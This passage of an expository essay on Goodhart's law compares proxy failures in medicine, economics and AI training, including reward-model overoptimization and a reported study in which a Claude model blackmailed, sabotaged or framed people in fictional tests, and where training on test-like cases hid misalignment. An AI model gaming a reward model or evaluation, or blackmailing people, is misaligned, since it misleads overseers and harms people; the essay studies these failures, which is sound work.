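| Ordinary training | 3.52 | 1.86 | 50.0% | 23.4% |
| Penalty on distance from the original model | 3.78 | 1.42 | 54.8% | 18.2% |
| Length penalty | 3.85 | 1.32 | 56.2% | 16.8% |
| IR³ with penalized features | 4.38 | 0.41 | 67.2% | 8.2% |

A feature that is common in bad examples may only accompany the problem, not cause it. The retraining is better evidence of harm, because Beigi and colleagues intervened on the features as a group and the gold score rose. The method needs roughly 100 to 500 known examples of each kind of exploitation, so it can't find a kind that nobody has noticed. It also starts only after the original training has finished.

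### Staying close to the original model

The distance penalty in the table assumes a different diagnosis. If the reward model is reliable near the answers it learned from and unreliable far away, developers should keep the language model from moving too far. They therefore train it to maximize

average proxy score − c × KL divergence from the original model

where a larger c keeps it closer. This is the usual remedy for regime breakdown, much like limiting the dose of a drug.

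In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like stopping the training early. Once the model had moved a given distance, its gold score was the same whatever the size of the penalty. They warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings. The improvement from 3.52 to 3.78 that Beigi and colleagues found doesn't necessarily contradict it, because stopping earlier helps a model that would otherwise have gone past its peak.

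A distance penalty can't give a proxy a causal link to the goal. If length correlates with answer quality but doesn't cause it, a weaker push toward long answers wastes less effort but still doesn't improve them. The penalty also applies to all changes alike, so it limits useful ones along with useless ones.

Limiting KL divergence can fail even when the divergence stays small, if the reward model's errors have heavy tails. Majka and El-Mhamdi describe a proof by Kwa and colleagues that a model can then always reach an arbitrarily high proxy score with a small KL divergence and a low true score. Suppose, for example, that the original model writes a certain nonsense answer once in a million times, and the reward model mistakenly gives it 1,000 points. If training raises the answer's frequency to 1%, the average score goes up by about 10 points, but the other 99% of answers are no better than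 before. The KL divergence is only about 0.08, less than half of what results from sampling two answers and keeping the better one.

Developers can also collect new human comparisons as the model changes and train a new reward model on them, which extends the tested range instead of keeping the model inside it. Under some simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the same total distance into k rounds adds βd ln k to the gold score in reinforcement learning. α stays the same in their calculation, so the extra rounds should not help with regressional failures, or with causal ones that look the same.

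That may be too pessimistic about causal failures. Once training has made answers longer without making them more informative, people who compare the new answers can see that the extra length is worthless. Their choices would then give the next reward model's training data evidence that the original data lacked. This depends on people noticing the padding, and on developers collecting the comparisons before training shifts the model toward another feature.

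### Training on cases like the test

A safety test can fail as a proxy in much the same way. Anthropic tests its Claude models with fictional dilemmas in which a model could reach its goal by blackmailing someone, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this behavior in Claude Sonnet 4, an older model that misbehaved in 22% of the tests.

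Training the model first on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the AI behaved well lowered the rate only to 15%. Using a reward model to choose the training examples worked even worse, probably because its scores were a poor measure of good behavior in such unusual situations. Examples in which the AI also explained its ethical reasoning lowered the rate to about 3%, and a larger set of them lowered it to about 1%.

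Training on dilemmas like the test greatly improved results on the test but did not reduce misbehavior on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

A dataset in which a user faces the dilemma and the AI gives advice worked better. It looked much less like the test, but it produced the same improvement on it with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million. The resulting model also had the best overall score on the audits.

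A shared cause would explain this. If a model's general values influence both its test results and its behavior elsewhere, the test is informative as long as nobody trains on it. Training on similar dilemmas can change the results directly without changing the values much, while practice in giving ethical advice may change the values themselves.

The model may instead have learned to behave well, but only in situations similar to its training. That behavior would then depend on background conditions, and more varied examples might extend it to other situations. Kutasov and colleagues found some support for this in another experiment. When they added tool descriptions and more varied instructions to ordinary safety training, the model improved faster on the dilemmas, even though it never needed the tools.

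## What limited data can and cannot tell apart

Cardiologists who disagree about Lp(a) have read the same trial, and economists who disagree about the Phillips curve mostly use the same national statistics. More data of the same kind may not settle either dispute, as the two invented worlds show. In World A, the proxy X raises the goal G until X reaches 3, and lowers it after that. In World B, a shared cause drives both, and X has no effect on G. When X is below 3, the observed cases have the same distribution in both worlds, so collecting more of them doesn't help distinguish the two.

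Jakobsen (2021), in *Causality and Generalizability*, makes the general point with an equation much like the analyst's:

Y = γX + ε

As a statistical model, Y = γX + noise describes only which values of X and Y occur together, though it looks like a description of how X produces Y. Anyone who concludes that raising X would raise Y is also assuming that some mechanism produces Y from X, and that it keeps working the same way when someone changes X. Jakobsen says that inferring causal effects from observational data always requires some assumptions that can't be falsified.

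Fairly modest assumptions are sometimes enough to tell the two worlds apart. These two are unusually hard to separate because everything in World B is normally distributed. Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2021) note in *A causal framework for distribution generalization* that if all the relations are linear and the noise is not normally distributed, researchers can recover the causal effect from observation alone. But the answer then depends on the assumption about the noise, so changing X a little and observing G is usually safer.

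### What a small push costs

Suppose researchers set X to 0 in one group and to some higher value in another, then compare the average G. They want an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real, with the usual 5% two-sided test. If G has a variance of 1 in each group, they need about

subjects per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ effect²

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection (the test's power). Setting X to 1 raises G by 0.5 in World A, so the trial needs about 63 subjects per group.

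| Value of X in the treated group | Effect on G in World A | Subjects needed per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.1 | 1,570 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 252 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 2 | 1 | 16 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 63 |
| 4.5 | 0 | No number is enough |

Halving a change in X quadruples the data needed to detect its effect, so researchers have a good reason to make larger changes. But larger changes make the effect easier to detect only up to the bend at X = 3. At X = 4.5, the gain below 3 and the loss above it cancel, so G averages 0, just as it does in World B. A trial at that value could never distinguish the two worlds, however large it was. A trial at X = 6 would distinguish them, but X does harm at that value, and someone who saw only that result might never try the lower values that help.

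Real trials usually have to be much larger than this, partly because many count events that most patients never have. Even with 3,414 patients, AIM-HIGH was too small to test the prediction about HDL from cohort studies.

### Why a null result is harder to read

Suppose an analyst thinks the two worlds are equally likely and runs the trial at X = 1 with 63 subjects per group. The trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant rise in G in World A and a 2.5% chance in World B. If it finds one, World A is 32 times as likely as World B. If it doesn't, World B is only about five times as likely as World A, because the trial would miss the effect in World A 20% of the time.

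That is the best case, since the analyst knows that only two worlds are possible. In practice, a positive result from a clean intervention shows that raising the proxy raises the goal at the values tested, but not where this stops being true. G would rise by 0.5 at X = 1 whether the bend was at 3, at 1.5 or nowhere. The intervention also has to be clean, meaning that it doesn't affect the goal except through the proxy. Anacetrapib raised HDL and reduced coronary events, but it also lowered LDL, which can account for the whole benefit.

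A null result has at least four possible explanations. One is that the proxy has no causal link to the goal, which is probably why dalcetrapib failed. Another is that the researchers changed the proxy only within a range where it has little effect on the goal, although it has a large effect elsewhere. For example, extra doxorubicin didn't help women who were already getting the standard dose, but cutting the dose well below the standard led to more deaths.

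The trial may also be too small to detect the effect. With 63 subjects per group, the 95% confidence interval extends about 0.35 on either side of the estimate. An estimate of 0 would rule out an effect of 0.5, but not the 0.2 that would remain if most of the correlation came from a shared cause. Detecting an effect of 0.2 would take about 390 subjects per group. Finally, an off-target effect may have cancelled a real benefit, as many cardiologists suspected with torcetrapib.

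Each of these explanations needs a different experiment to test it. To look for a flat stretch, researchers have to change the proxy in another part of its range. To find a small effect, they need a larger trial, and to rule out an off-target effect, they need another way of changing the proxy. The case against HDL is strong because cardiologists eventually did all three. After a single null trial, people who still believe that changing the proxy affects the goal can choose whichever explanation fits that belief. They may be right, so it matters whether anyone then tests the explanation.

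### Inside and beyond the tested range

Christiansen and colleagues worked out what is possible when data are unlimited but come from a limited range. In a simplified form, their model is

X = a result of hidden causes and noise

Y = f(X) + a contribution from hidden causes and noise

The causal function f describes how Y changes when someone sets X. It has a bend in World A and is zero everywhere in World B. Christiansen and colleagues ask when data from ordinary conditions are enough to find a good rule for predicting Y after an intervention. They judge a rule by its worst average squared error across the interventions considered. They say generalization holds if the data are enough to find a rule whose worst error is about as low as possible.

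Inside the tested range, the main condition for it to hold is that the data determine f there. Data from ordinary observation often don't. Christiansen and colleagues give the example of a single X with linear relations and normal distributions, as in World B. The data there fit f(X) = 0 with a strong shared cause, f(X) = 0.5X with none, and everything in between.

Researchers can often overcome this problem with an instrument, a variable that affects X, has no link to the hidden causes, and influences Y only through X. Examples include random assignment in a trial and a suitable gene variant in Mendelian randomization. Once researchers have used an instrument to learn f across the tested range, they can predict the effect of setting X to any value in that range.

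Whether existing data can settle a prediction also depends on how people change X. Suppose doctors start adjusting a drug's dose to how frail each patient looks, but nobody records frailty. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if an intervention ties X to a hidden cause in this way, two models can agree on all the existing data, and even on f, yet predict different results. A dose well within the tested range can therefore go with outcomes that nobody predicted, because the new policy has created a new correlation between dose and frailty.

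If f could be any continuous function, no amount of data can determine it beyond the tested range. Suppose the data stop at X = 3, and someone proposes a rule for predicting Y at every value of X. Another continuous causal function could match the true one up to 3, then move smoothly away until it is 10 units above the rule's prediction throughout a region with no data, such as the values from 5 to 7.

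Every existing observation fits the new function exactly as well as the true one, because the two differ only where there are no observations. But if the new function were correct and someone set X to 6, the rule would miss by 10 units in addition to the noise, which would add 100 to its average squared error. A gap of 1,000 units would add a million. The same construction works against any rule, so no rule can guarantee a small error outside the observed range, even if researchers know f perfectly inside it.

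The theorem may sound more alarming than it is, since nobody expects a real dose-response curve to jump by 1,000 units. But it does establish that any prediction beyond the data depends on an assumption about the curve's shape. If f has to be a straight line, for instance, its values inside the range determine it everywhere, and Christiansen and colleagues prove that generalization then holds at any distance. The analyst who predicted G = 3 at X = 6 had assumed a straight line, perhaps without noticing. A weaker assumption, such as a limit on the curve's steepness, allows approximate predictions close to the range.

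A normally distributed X has no upper limit, so the data in World A would eventually cover every value. But any actual sample has a largest value, and Christiansen and colleagues point out that researchers still have to restrict the curve to predict beyond it.

The right kind of data from inside the tested range, such as a randomized trial, can reveal a mistaken causal structure, but no data from inside the range can rule out a breakdown outside it. Similarly, *Embedded Agency* compares the difference between regressional and extremal Goodhart to the difference between interpolation, which fills in gaps between known points, and extrapolation, which goes past them. It calls extremal failures harder to anticipate because behavior can change sharply with little or no warning.

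### Methods that extrapolate anyway

People often have to predict beyond their data. Christiansen and colleagues propose a statistical method for this called NILE, which fits a flexible curve inside the tested range, then extends it on each side as a straight line with the curve's slope at that edge.

NILE also uses an instrument to correct for hidden shared causes. If the instrument still predicts a fitted curve's errors, the curve probably includes some of the shared causes' influence along with the effect of X. NILE therefore fits the curve to the observed values of Y while penalizing any relation between the errors and the instrument. It sets the penalty just high enough that a statistical test no longer detects that relation.

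Christiansen and colleagues tested NILE on simulated datasets of 200 observations each. An existing method that uses instruments but isn't built to extrapolate did slightly better within the range of the data, while NILE did much better outside it. Ordinary regression was inaccurate when the hidden cause was strong. All the true curves in these simulations became straight lines near the edge of the data, as NILE assumes, so the results don't show how often that assumption holds for drugs or economies.

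Suppose researchers have a good instrument and plenty of data up to X = 3. In World B, NILE would estimate a flat line and correctly predict that setting X to 6 does nothing. In World A, it would extend the slope of 0.5 past the bend, as the analyst did, and wrongly predict a gain instead of a loss. If the instrument had no influence on X, NILE would give the same answer as ordinary regression and would be wrong in World B too.

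Engression, a method developed by the statisticians Xinwei Shen and Nicolai Meinshausen, relies on a different assumption. It assumes that noise enters before the curve does its work:

Y = g(X + noise)

A case with a recorded X of 2.9 may then have behaved as if X were 3.3. Such cases carry some information about the curve just past the edge of the data, so the method can extend the curve a short way without assuming that it is straight. But if the noise enters afterward, as in World A, the bend has not affected any case with X below 3, so the data carry no information about it. Because engression describes observed data, it does not by itself correct for a shared cause.

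A formula that has already extrapolated well can still fail later. The formula Gao and colleagues fitted to best-of-n sampling predicted results far beyond the data they used to choose it. But they advise caution about extending their formulas to more capable AI systems, which might learn to manipulate the reward model deliberately. The models in their experiments couldn't do this, so the measurements don't show what would happen with a model that could.

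### Vitamin D and the shape of a curve

People with little vitamin D in their blood have more heart disease and strokes and a higher risk of death, but several large randomized trials of supplements found no benefit. Researchers tried to defend the causal link by arguing that the trials had tested vitamin D in a range where more of it makes no difference. Most people in such trials weren't deficient, because researchers typically recruited them without regard to their vitamin D levels. Supplements may help only people who are deficient.

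The observational data seem to support this. Sofianopoulou, Kaptoge and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating dose–response relationships for vitamin D with coronary heart disease*, pooled 33 studies that followed 500,962 people. Above about 50 nmol/L, vitamin D levels had little relation to the risk of heart disease or stroke. Below that, the risk rose more and more steeply as levels fell. If this curve is causal, giving supplements to people who already have 60 nmol/L should not lower their risk, which would fit the trial results. But the same curve could appear if serious illness keeps people indoors, out of the sunlight their skin needs to make vitamin D.

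Mendelian randomization seemed to offer a way to decide. The usual version estimates one average effect for a whole population. *Causal inference in health and disease* (Lovegrove, Howles and colleagues, 2024) says this version assumes that the relation between the genes and the exposure is the same throughout that population. To find the shape of the curve, researchers have to estimate the effect separately at low, medium and high levels of the exposure.

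Comparing genes only among people with low vitamin D would bias the natural experiment. A person whose level is low despite favorable genes probably has some other reason for it, such as poor health, so favorable genes would be associated with poor health in this group. The residual method is meant to avoid this. Researchers subtract the part of each person's level that the genes predict, group people by what remains, and estimate the effect of vitamin D in each group.

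Sofianopoulou and colleagues used this method in an earlier version of their study, published in 2021. It suggested that more vitamin D protects people with low levels, as defenders of supplements had proposed.

Some results were impossible, however. The treatment was estimated to slightly increase the risk of death from cardiovascular disease in the whole population but to reduce it in every group within that population. A treatment that helps every group can't harm the population on average. The journal published an expression of concern and later retracted the paper.

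*Violation of the constant genetic effect assumption can result in biased estimates* (Burgess, 2023) explains what probably went wrong. The subtraction works only if a given genetic difference changes everyone's vitamin D by the same amount, but the genes had about five times as much effect in the group with the most vitamin D as in the group with the least. The remainder therefore still depended on people's genes, which brought back the problem the method was meant to avoid.

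A newer approach, the doubly-ranked method, ranks people by genetic score and divides them into sets of ten with nearly equal scores. The person with the lowest vitamin D in each set goes into the first group, the next lowest into the second, and so on. Every group then contains people with the full range of genetic scores. The method doesn't require the genes to have the same effect on everyone, but it does assume that different genes wouldn't change how people rank by vitamin D.

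Burgess compared the residual and doubly-ranked methods on UK Biobank data, dividing people into ten equal groups. In the group with the least vitamin D, the residual method gave 29% lower odds of death for each additional 10 nmol/L, with a confidence interval from 19% to 37% lower. The doubly-ranked method gave only 3% lower odds, with an interval from 25% lower to 25% higher. Burgess also applied the residual method to vitamin D on a logarithmic scale, which makes the genetic effect more even. The odds were then 14% lower for a similar rise in vitamin D, and the interval just included no effect.

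The revised study by Sofianopoulou and colleagues uses the doubly-ranked method on 386,406 people. For each additional 10 nmol/L of vitamin D, the odds of coronary heart disease were 2% lower, the odds of stroke 1% higher and the odds of death 1% lower. All three intervals include zero and stay within 5% in either direction. None of the ten groups showed a clear benefit.

The new method doesn't settle the matter, because it has problems too. Researchers have checked it with negative controls, which are outcomes that the supposed cause can't affect. In *Challenges in undertaking non-linear Mendelian randomization*, Wade, Hamilton and colleagues (2023) used sex as a negative control for body mass index (BMI). With both methods, a higher BMI seemed to make people more likely to be male in several of the lower-BMI groups, and less likely in the highest ones. Wade and colleagues had earlier used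 the residual method to estimate the curve relating BMI to mortality. They now say that their curve may well be unreliable, and that the same concern applies to more than 70 other papers.

Hamilton, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Non-linear Mendelian randomization*, ran similar checks for vitamin D, BMI and LDL. The doubly-ranked method did fairly well when testing vitamin D's effect on age, mostly finding none, but it found that vitamin D influenced people's sex in the higher groups. It did much worse for LDL. In one group, raising LDL by 1 mmol/L appeared to make people almost six years older.

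Hamilton and colleagues also tested LDL cholesterol, where trials have already shown the shape of the curve. In a combined analysis of 34 trials, stronger LDL-lowering treatment cut heart attacks by 36% where patients started with LDL above 4 mmol/L, and by 15% where they started below 2.5. The doubly-ranked method gave the opposite pattern, with the largest effects in people with the lowest LDL. Hamilton's team asked researchers to stop publishing results from either method until someone shows that the methods work.

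So there is no longer genetic evidence that vitamin D helps deficient people, but there is also no strong evidence that it doesn't. Sofianopoulou and colleagues conclude that large benefits are unlikely even for people with low levels. That may be right, but the conclusion is slightly stronger than their data on those people support. The UK Biobank interval for the lowest group allows a 25% reduction in the odds of death for each 10 nmol/L increase in vitamin D.

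The average for the whole population is much more precise, but it can't replace an estimate for deficient people. The genes raise vitamin D most in people who already have plenty, so the average mostly reflects people for whom extra vitamin D was expected to make little difference. The genes barely change levels in deficient people, who were expected to benefit most. A randomized trial that recruited enough people, all of them deficient, would be a far better test.

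The first genetic study was persuasive partly because it gave the same curve as the observational data. But Sofianopoulou and colleagues now say that the residual method can reproduce confounded associations when its assumption fails. If that happened here, the two results shared a source of error, so their agreement was not independent confirmation.

### Is a change of regime just an omitted variable?

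One could object that regime breakdown and mistaken causal structure are the same failure, because something must make a relation change form, and the analyst's mistake was to leave that variable out. If the analyst had included it, a single relation would have held throughout. Manheim and Garrabrant's formula for a change of regime is open to this objection. It adds x to the proxy below a threshold and y above it, and a critic can call whatever switches x to y a missing variable.

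Mateusz's classification in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* seems to support the critic, because adding a variable to the diagram could turn an error about function into an error about structure without any change in the world.

World A can in fact be rewritten this way. Let W be some harmful by-product that appears only when X is above 3, and let W equal X − 3 from there on. Then

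World A: G = 0.5X − 1.5W + noise

World B: G = √0.5 · Z + noise

The first equation no longer has a bend, and in each world the analyst has left out one variable. But W is an effect of X, while Z is a cause of X. Setting X to 1 in World A leaves W at zero and raises G by 0.5. Setting X to 1 in World B changes neither Z nor G. The new description doesn't change the effect of a small increase in X, so the distinction still matters to anyone who wants to know whether raising X will raise G.

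Asking how the missing variable relates to the proxy and the goal is therefore more useful than asking whether one exists. If it causes both, the correlation can mislead people at every value of the proxy. If it is a consequence of pushing the proxy too far, the proxy works until that consequence appears. If it is a background condition unrelated to the proxy, like the temperature of Woodward's spring, a push that works now could fail later.

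The critic is right that the missing variable is worth looking for. In the invented tumor with 1% resistant cells, doctors who could count those cells and knew how they responded could have predicted the plateau without giving anyone five times the standard dose. They would be reasoning from the cause of the plateau rather than extrapolating a curve.

The Phillips curve is a harder case because its missing variable, expected inflation, takes time to respond. Inflation would appear to lower unemployment in a one-year test but not in a five-year one. With Lp(a), a short test could instead miss a real effect, if five years of treatment do little but forty years would do a lot. A small change to the proxy is a fair test only if it lasts about as long as the policy it is meant to represent.

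### Where the six cases stand

The deciding evidence in the table is whatever did most to separate the two diagnoses, or has come closest to it so far.

| Case | Data before the failure | Deciding evidence | Present verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raising HDL cholesterol | Cohort studies, and trials of older drugs that also changed other blood fats | Trials of several drugs with different side effects, and gene variants that raise HDL and little else | Mistaken causal structure, though a small benefit remains possible |
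| High-dose chemotherapy | Randomized trials at standard and lower doses, and uncontrolled transplant studies | Randomized trials above the standard dose | Regime breakdown: the benefit leveled off, and patient selection had exaggerated it |
| Steering language models | Activations recorded while models processed ordinary text | Tests at many steering strengths, compared with random directions | Both failures occur, depending on the direction and the model |
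| Phillips curve | Decades in which expected inflation hardly moved, then decades with few tight labor markets | The 1970s for the original trade-off; city comparisons for the bend, which are not conclusive | The original trade-off was closer to mistaken structure; a sharp bend looks doubtful, but a mild one is plausible |
| Lowering Lp(a) | Cohort and genetic studies of lifelong levels | One large trial of one drug, with four more trials running | Undecided; the predicted benefit of late treatment was too high |
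| Training on a reward model | Human comparisons of answers written before the training | Rewritten answers and length penalties, neither of which settles it | Undecided for length as a whole; padding has no clear benefit, but useful detail also takes space |

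## How far to trust a lever under each diagnosis

A lever that fails through regime breakdown is worth keeping, but people should limit how far they push it. Women with breast cancer still benefit from chemotherapy at the standard dose, and many steering directions work well at moderate strengths. If a lever fails through mistaken causal structure, no setting helps, and people need a different target. Cardiologists prevent heart attacks by lowering LDL rather than raising HDL, though they can still use HDL to estimate a patient's risk.

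Demski and Garrabrant make a similar distinction in *Embedded Agency*. For extremal failures, they look for a way to optimize somewhat but not too much. For causal failures, they say the only protection is to work out counterfactuals, or what would happen if someone acted differently.

### The cost of a wrong diagnosis

People who wrongly think that a useless lever works in moderation will keep using it. Patients might keep taking niacin at a lower dose, for instance, and still have some of its side effects. The delay in looking for a better target may do more harm than the side effects. This mistake can last a long time because people can always blame the dose when nothing improves.

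The opposite mistake is to discard a lever that works in moderation. Doctors may have done this with steroids for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. In 1987, two trials of very high doses found no benefit and possibly more deaths from secondary infections, according to *Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*. In 1992, the Infectious Diseases Society of America advised against routine steroid use in severe sepsis. In 2002, a French trial of low doses over seven days found 53% mortality, compared with 63% on placebo. By the usual conversion between steroids, a single dose in the 1987 trials was about 50 times the daily dose in the French trial.

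*Corticosteroids for severe sepsis* reports that in 12 pooled trials, low to moderate doses reduced deaths within 28 days by 16% (95% confidence interval 3% to 28%). Short courses of high doses had no effect or did harm. The benefit of low doses is still uncertain because, according to *The Japanese Clinical Practice Guidelines for Management of Sepsis and Septic Shock*, two large trials in 2018 found different effects on mortality. The low-dose courses were also longer, so dose may not explain the whole difference. *Corticosteroids for sepsis and septic shock* notes that international guidelines now weakly recommend low doses for patients in septic shock who need drugs to maintain their blood pressure. If low doses do save lives, some patients died in the 1990s because doctors had given up on steroids after testing doses that were too high.

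### A worked decision

The two invented worlds show how to weigh these mistakes. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60% chance of World A, where raising X helps up to 3 and then does harm, and a 40% chance of World B, where X has no effect. Each unit of push costs 0.1, in the same units as the goal G. The expected value of a push is then

0.6 × (G in World A) − 0.1 × push

Pushing X to 3, for example, is worth 0.6 × 1.5 − 0.3 = 0.6.

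Pushing X to 3 wastes 0.3 if World B is true, while discarding the lever gives up a net gain of 1.2 if World A is true. The possible loss is a quarter of the possible gain, so the push is worthwhile if the chance of World A is above 20%. If the cost were 0.4 per unit, that chance would have to be above 80%, and the analyst should leave X alone.

The analyst could first run the earlier trial at X = 1, with 63 people per group. A significant rise in G would increase the chance of World A from 60% to 98%, while a nonsignificant result would reduce it to about 24%.

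| Push | Expected value before the trial | After a positive trial | After a null trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 1.17 | 0.05 |
| 6 | −1.5 | −2.07 | −0.95 |

The positive trial nearly doubles the value of pushing X to 3, but it makes pushing X to 6 look worse. This is because X can do harm at 6 only if it affects G, and the trial is evidence that it does. After a null trial, pushing X to 3 is still very slightly worthwhile, because a trial this small often misses a real effect.

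These figures assume that the analyst knows where the bend is, which a trial at X = 1 can't show. If the data stop at X = 3, the bend could be at 3, at 5 or nowhere, and setting X to 6 would give a G of −1.5, 1.5 or 3 respectively. A positive trial is good evidence that a small push on X will raise G, but people could easily mistake it for evidence that the line holds at every value of X.

### How wrong a prediction can be outside the data

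Although no guarantee is possible for an arbitrary continuous curve, Christiansen and colleagues prove a limit on the error beyond the tested range for curves with a maximum steepness, K. Suppose a prediction rule matches the causal function exactly inside the tested range, and neither is ever steeper than K, upward or downward. Suppose also that every intervention removes confounding, meaning that it sets X independently of any hidden causes. Then

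excess worst-case squared error ≤ 4δ²K²

Here δ is the farthest any intervention goes beyond the tested range, and "excess" means the error above that of the best possible rule. In the worst case, the rule rises with slope K past the edge of the data while the true curve falls with slope K. The gap between them then grows by 2K per unit of distance, so it is at most 2Kδ, and squaring this gives the bound.

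With a maximum slope of 0.5, the excess error is at most 1 at distance 1 and at most 9 at distance 3. The variance of G in ordinary data is only about 1, so the guarantee is nearly useless by distance 3. It is even weaker if some of the interventions leave X linked to hidden causes, because the bound then gains a term, 4δK√V, where V is the variance that hidden causes and noise add to the outcome. If V is 0.75, the term adds about 1.7 at distance 1 and 5.2 at distance 3.

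The analyst can't get K from data inside the range. In World A the slope is 0.5 everywhere below 3, so 0.5 looks like a reasonable value for K, but beyond 3 the slope is −1. The analyst's line predicts 3 at X = 6, where G averages −1.5, so the squared error is 20.25, more than twice the limit of 9 that K = 0.5 gives. The correct K is 1, which gives a limit of 36.

*Extrapolation-Aware Nonparametric Statistical Inference* (Pfister and Bühlmann, 2024) proposes the assumption that slopes outside the data are no more extreme than those inside. This is often sensible, and it gives suitably wide limits when the observed slopes vary a lot. But in World A all the observed slopes are the same, so the upper and lower limits would both be exactly 3 at X = 6. The method would give a badly wrong prediction with no margin for error.

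A limit on the slope therefore has to come from other knowledge. Engineers can sometimes get one from physics or detailed simulations, as Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) note in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs with Multiple Cutoffs* (2022) presents a method for improving policies that depend on a cutoff score, and researchers who use it have to specify the limit themselves.

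### Why a strong optimizer makes this harder

Someone adjusting a lever by hand might try a few settings, but a strong optimizer, such as a program that compares millions of designs, searches for the highest predicted value anywhere. *Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (2026) explains that the design with that value often lies outside the data, because a model fitted to past cases can greatly overestimate unfamiliar ones.

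Suppose 100 familiar options and 100 unfamiliar ones are all equally good, and a model predicts their values with normally distributed errors. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.1 for the familiar options and 1 for the unfamiliar ones. On average, the best-looking familiar option will seem about 0.25 better than it is, and the best-looking unfamiliar one about 2.5 better. The optimizer will almost always choose an unfamiliar option because of a predicted gain that doesn't exist. With 10,000 unfamiliar options, the overestimate grows to about 3.9.

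A similar problem affects offline reinforcement learning, in which an AI agent learns from a fixed record of past actions and can't try new ones. According to *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026), an unconstrained agent drifts toward situations missing from the record, where it wrongly predicts high rewards.

A strong optimizer can also change many variables at once. The δ in the bound is the distance across all of them, so moving 100 variables 0.3 each beyond the data can add up to a distance of 3 (the square root of 100 × 0.3²). A combination can be new even when each variable stays within its tested range. For example, doctors may have treated many patients with a high dose of one drug or another, but none with high doses of both. More variables also give the optimizer more ways to raise the proxy without affecting the goal.

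Demski and Garrabrant discuss quantilization, a way to limit optimization. Someone specifies a trusted distribution of actions, and the optimizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction f of them instead of taking the single best. If the proxy's average error over the whole distribution is below c, the proxy overestimates the value of the chosen action by at most c/f on average, even if all the error is in that fraction. If c is 0.02, the limit is 0.2 when choosing from the top 10% and 2 when choosing from the top 1%.

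This is useful because nobody has to know which actions the proxy overrates. But *Embedded Agency* also points out that it is unclear where the trusted distribution should come from or how to estimate c. Making f smaller may keep improving the results until they suddenly get much worse. Like the distance penalties developers use to train language models, quantilization can't make a useless lever work.

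### Raising a lever in stages

People can raise a lever in small steps and check the goal after each one, instead of deciding in advance how far to push. In World A, someone who goes from 3 to 3.5 will lose 0.5 and can then go back. Smaller steps do less damage, but detecting that damage takes many more people.

Engineers use algorithms of this kind, such as SafeOpt, to tune machine controllers. They estimate which settings are safe and try only those. Fiedler and colleagues found that most implementations replace the proven margin of error with a rule of thumb, which removes the safety guarantee. Even the proven margin depends on a property of the unknown function that engineers cannot yet reliably estimate. In simulations, these problems led to unsafe choices.

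Fiedler and colleagues propose an algorithm whose safety depends only on a known maximum slope and a limit on the noise. These assumptions are easier to understand, but the maximum slope still has to be right. Suppose someone in World A is at X = 3, where G is 1.5, and must keep G from falling below 0. Ignoring noise, an assumed maximum slope of 0.5 would permit a step of 3, which would lower G to −1.5. The correct maximum of 1 permits a step of at most 1.5, which lowers G to 0.

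Staged increases can also fail when harm begins abruptly. BIA 10-2474 was an experimental drug for conditions such as pain and anxiety. The early stages of its first human trial included 84 volunteers and tested single doses of up to 100 mg and daily doses of up to 20 mg for ten days. The researchers reported no adverse effects, according to *Enhancing anandamide signalling through fatty acid amide hydrolase inhibition*. In January 2016 another group took 50 mg a day for five days and developed small bleeds in the brain. One volunteer died and four others went to the hospital.

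The daily dose was only half the largest single dose that earlier volunteers had taken. The five-day total, 250 mg, was only a quarter more than the 200 mg that people on 20 mg a day had taken over ten days. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* calls the harm a possible threshold effect that nobody had anticipated from the available data on safety and blood levels. Animal tests had shown some signs of danger, including weakness, poor coordination and nerve damage, but most of those data became public only after the trial. The harm may have come from the drug's effects on enzymes other than its target, so checking the target alone might not have revealed it.

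Monitoring would work better if systems showed signs of trouble before a sudden change. In theory, a system close to certain tipping points recovers more slowly from small disturbances. O'Brien, Deb and colleagues tested warning indicators based mainly on this idea, using plankton records from nine lakes (*Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, 2023). Most of the indicators did no better than chance, and few of the abrupt changes were of the type the theory describes.

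Warnings have appeared in laboratory experiments and in an experiment on a whole lake. But *Early Warnings of Regime Shift When the Ecosystem Structure Is Unknown* reports that there is no warning if something pushes the system too quickly, shocks are too large or measurements are too imprecise. So it makes sense to raise a lever slowly, but a warning still may not come.

### Delayed and irreversible harm

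Waiting between steps helps only if the harm would appear during the wait. Liski and Salanié (2026), in *Catastrophes, delays, and learning*, study a planner who raises a quantity, such as greenhouse gases in the atmosphere, toward an unknown threshold. Crossing the threshold triggers a catastrophe after a random delay, and the planner can't see the crossing. They call the chance that past increases have already triggered the catastrophe the "legacy of the past."

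Suppose there is a 20% chance that the latest increase crossed the threshold. If it did, the harm has roughly a 10% chance of arriving in each following year. After t years without harm, the chance that it is still on its way is

0.2e^(−0.1t) ÷ (0.8 + 0.2e^(−0.1t))

This is 18% after one year, 8% after ten and 3% after twenty. A year without trouble is therefore almost no reason to take the next step. Guillouet and Martimort (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Acting in the Darkness*, where crossing a threshold raises the rate at which a catastrophe can arrive. If the stock rose sharply only recently, survival so far provides almost no information.

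The planner's best response depends partly on whether retreating would reduce the damage. Liski and Salanié compare the situation to a skater on thin ice, who can turn back after the first crack and be closer to shore when the ice breaks. If retreating helps enough, a planner who thinks a catastrophe may be on its way should pull back and wait. As time passes without harm, the planner can start pushing again, possibly beyond the earlier level. If the damage would be about the same either way, a higher chance that the catastrophe is coming is a reason to push further and enjoy the benefits while they last.

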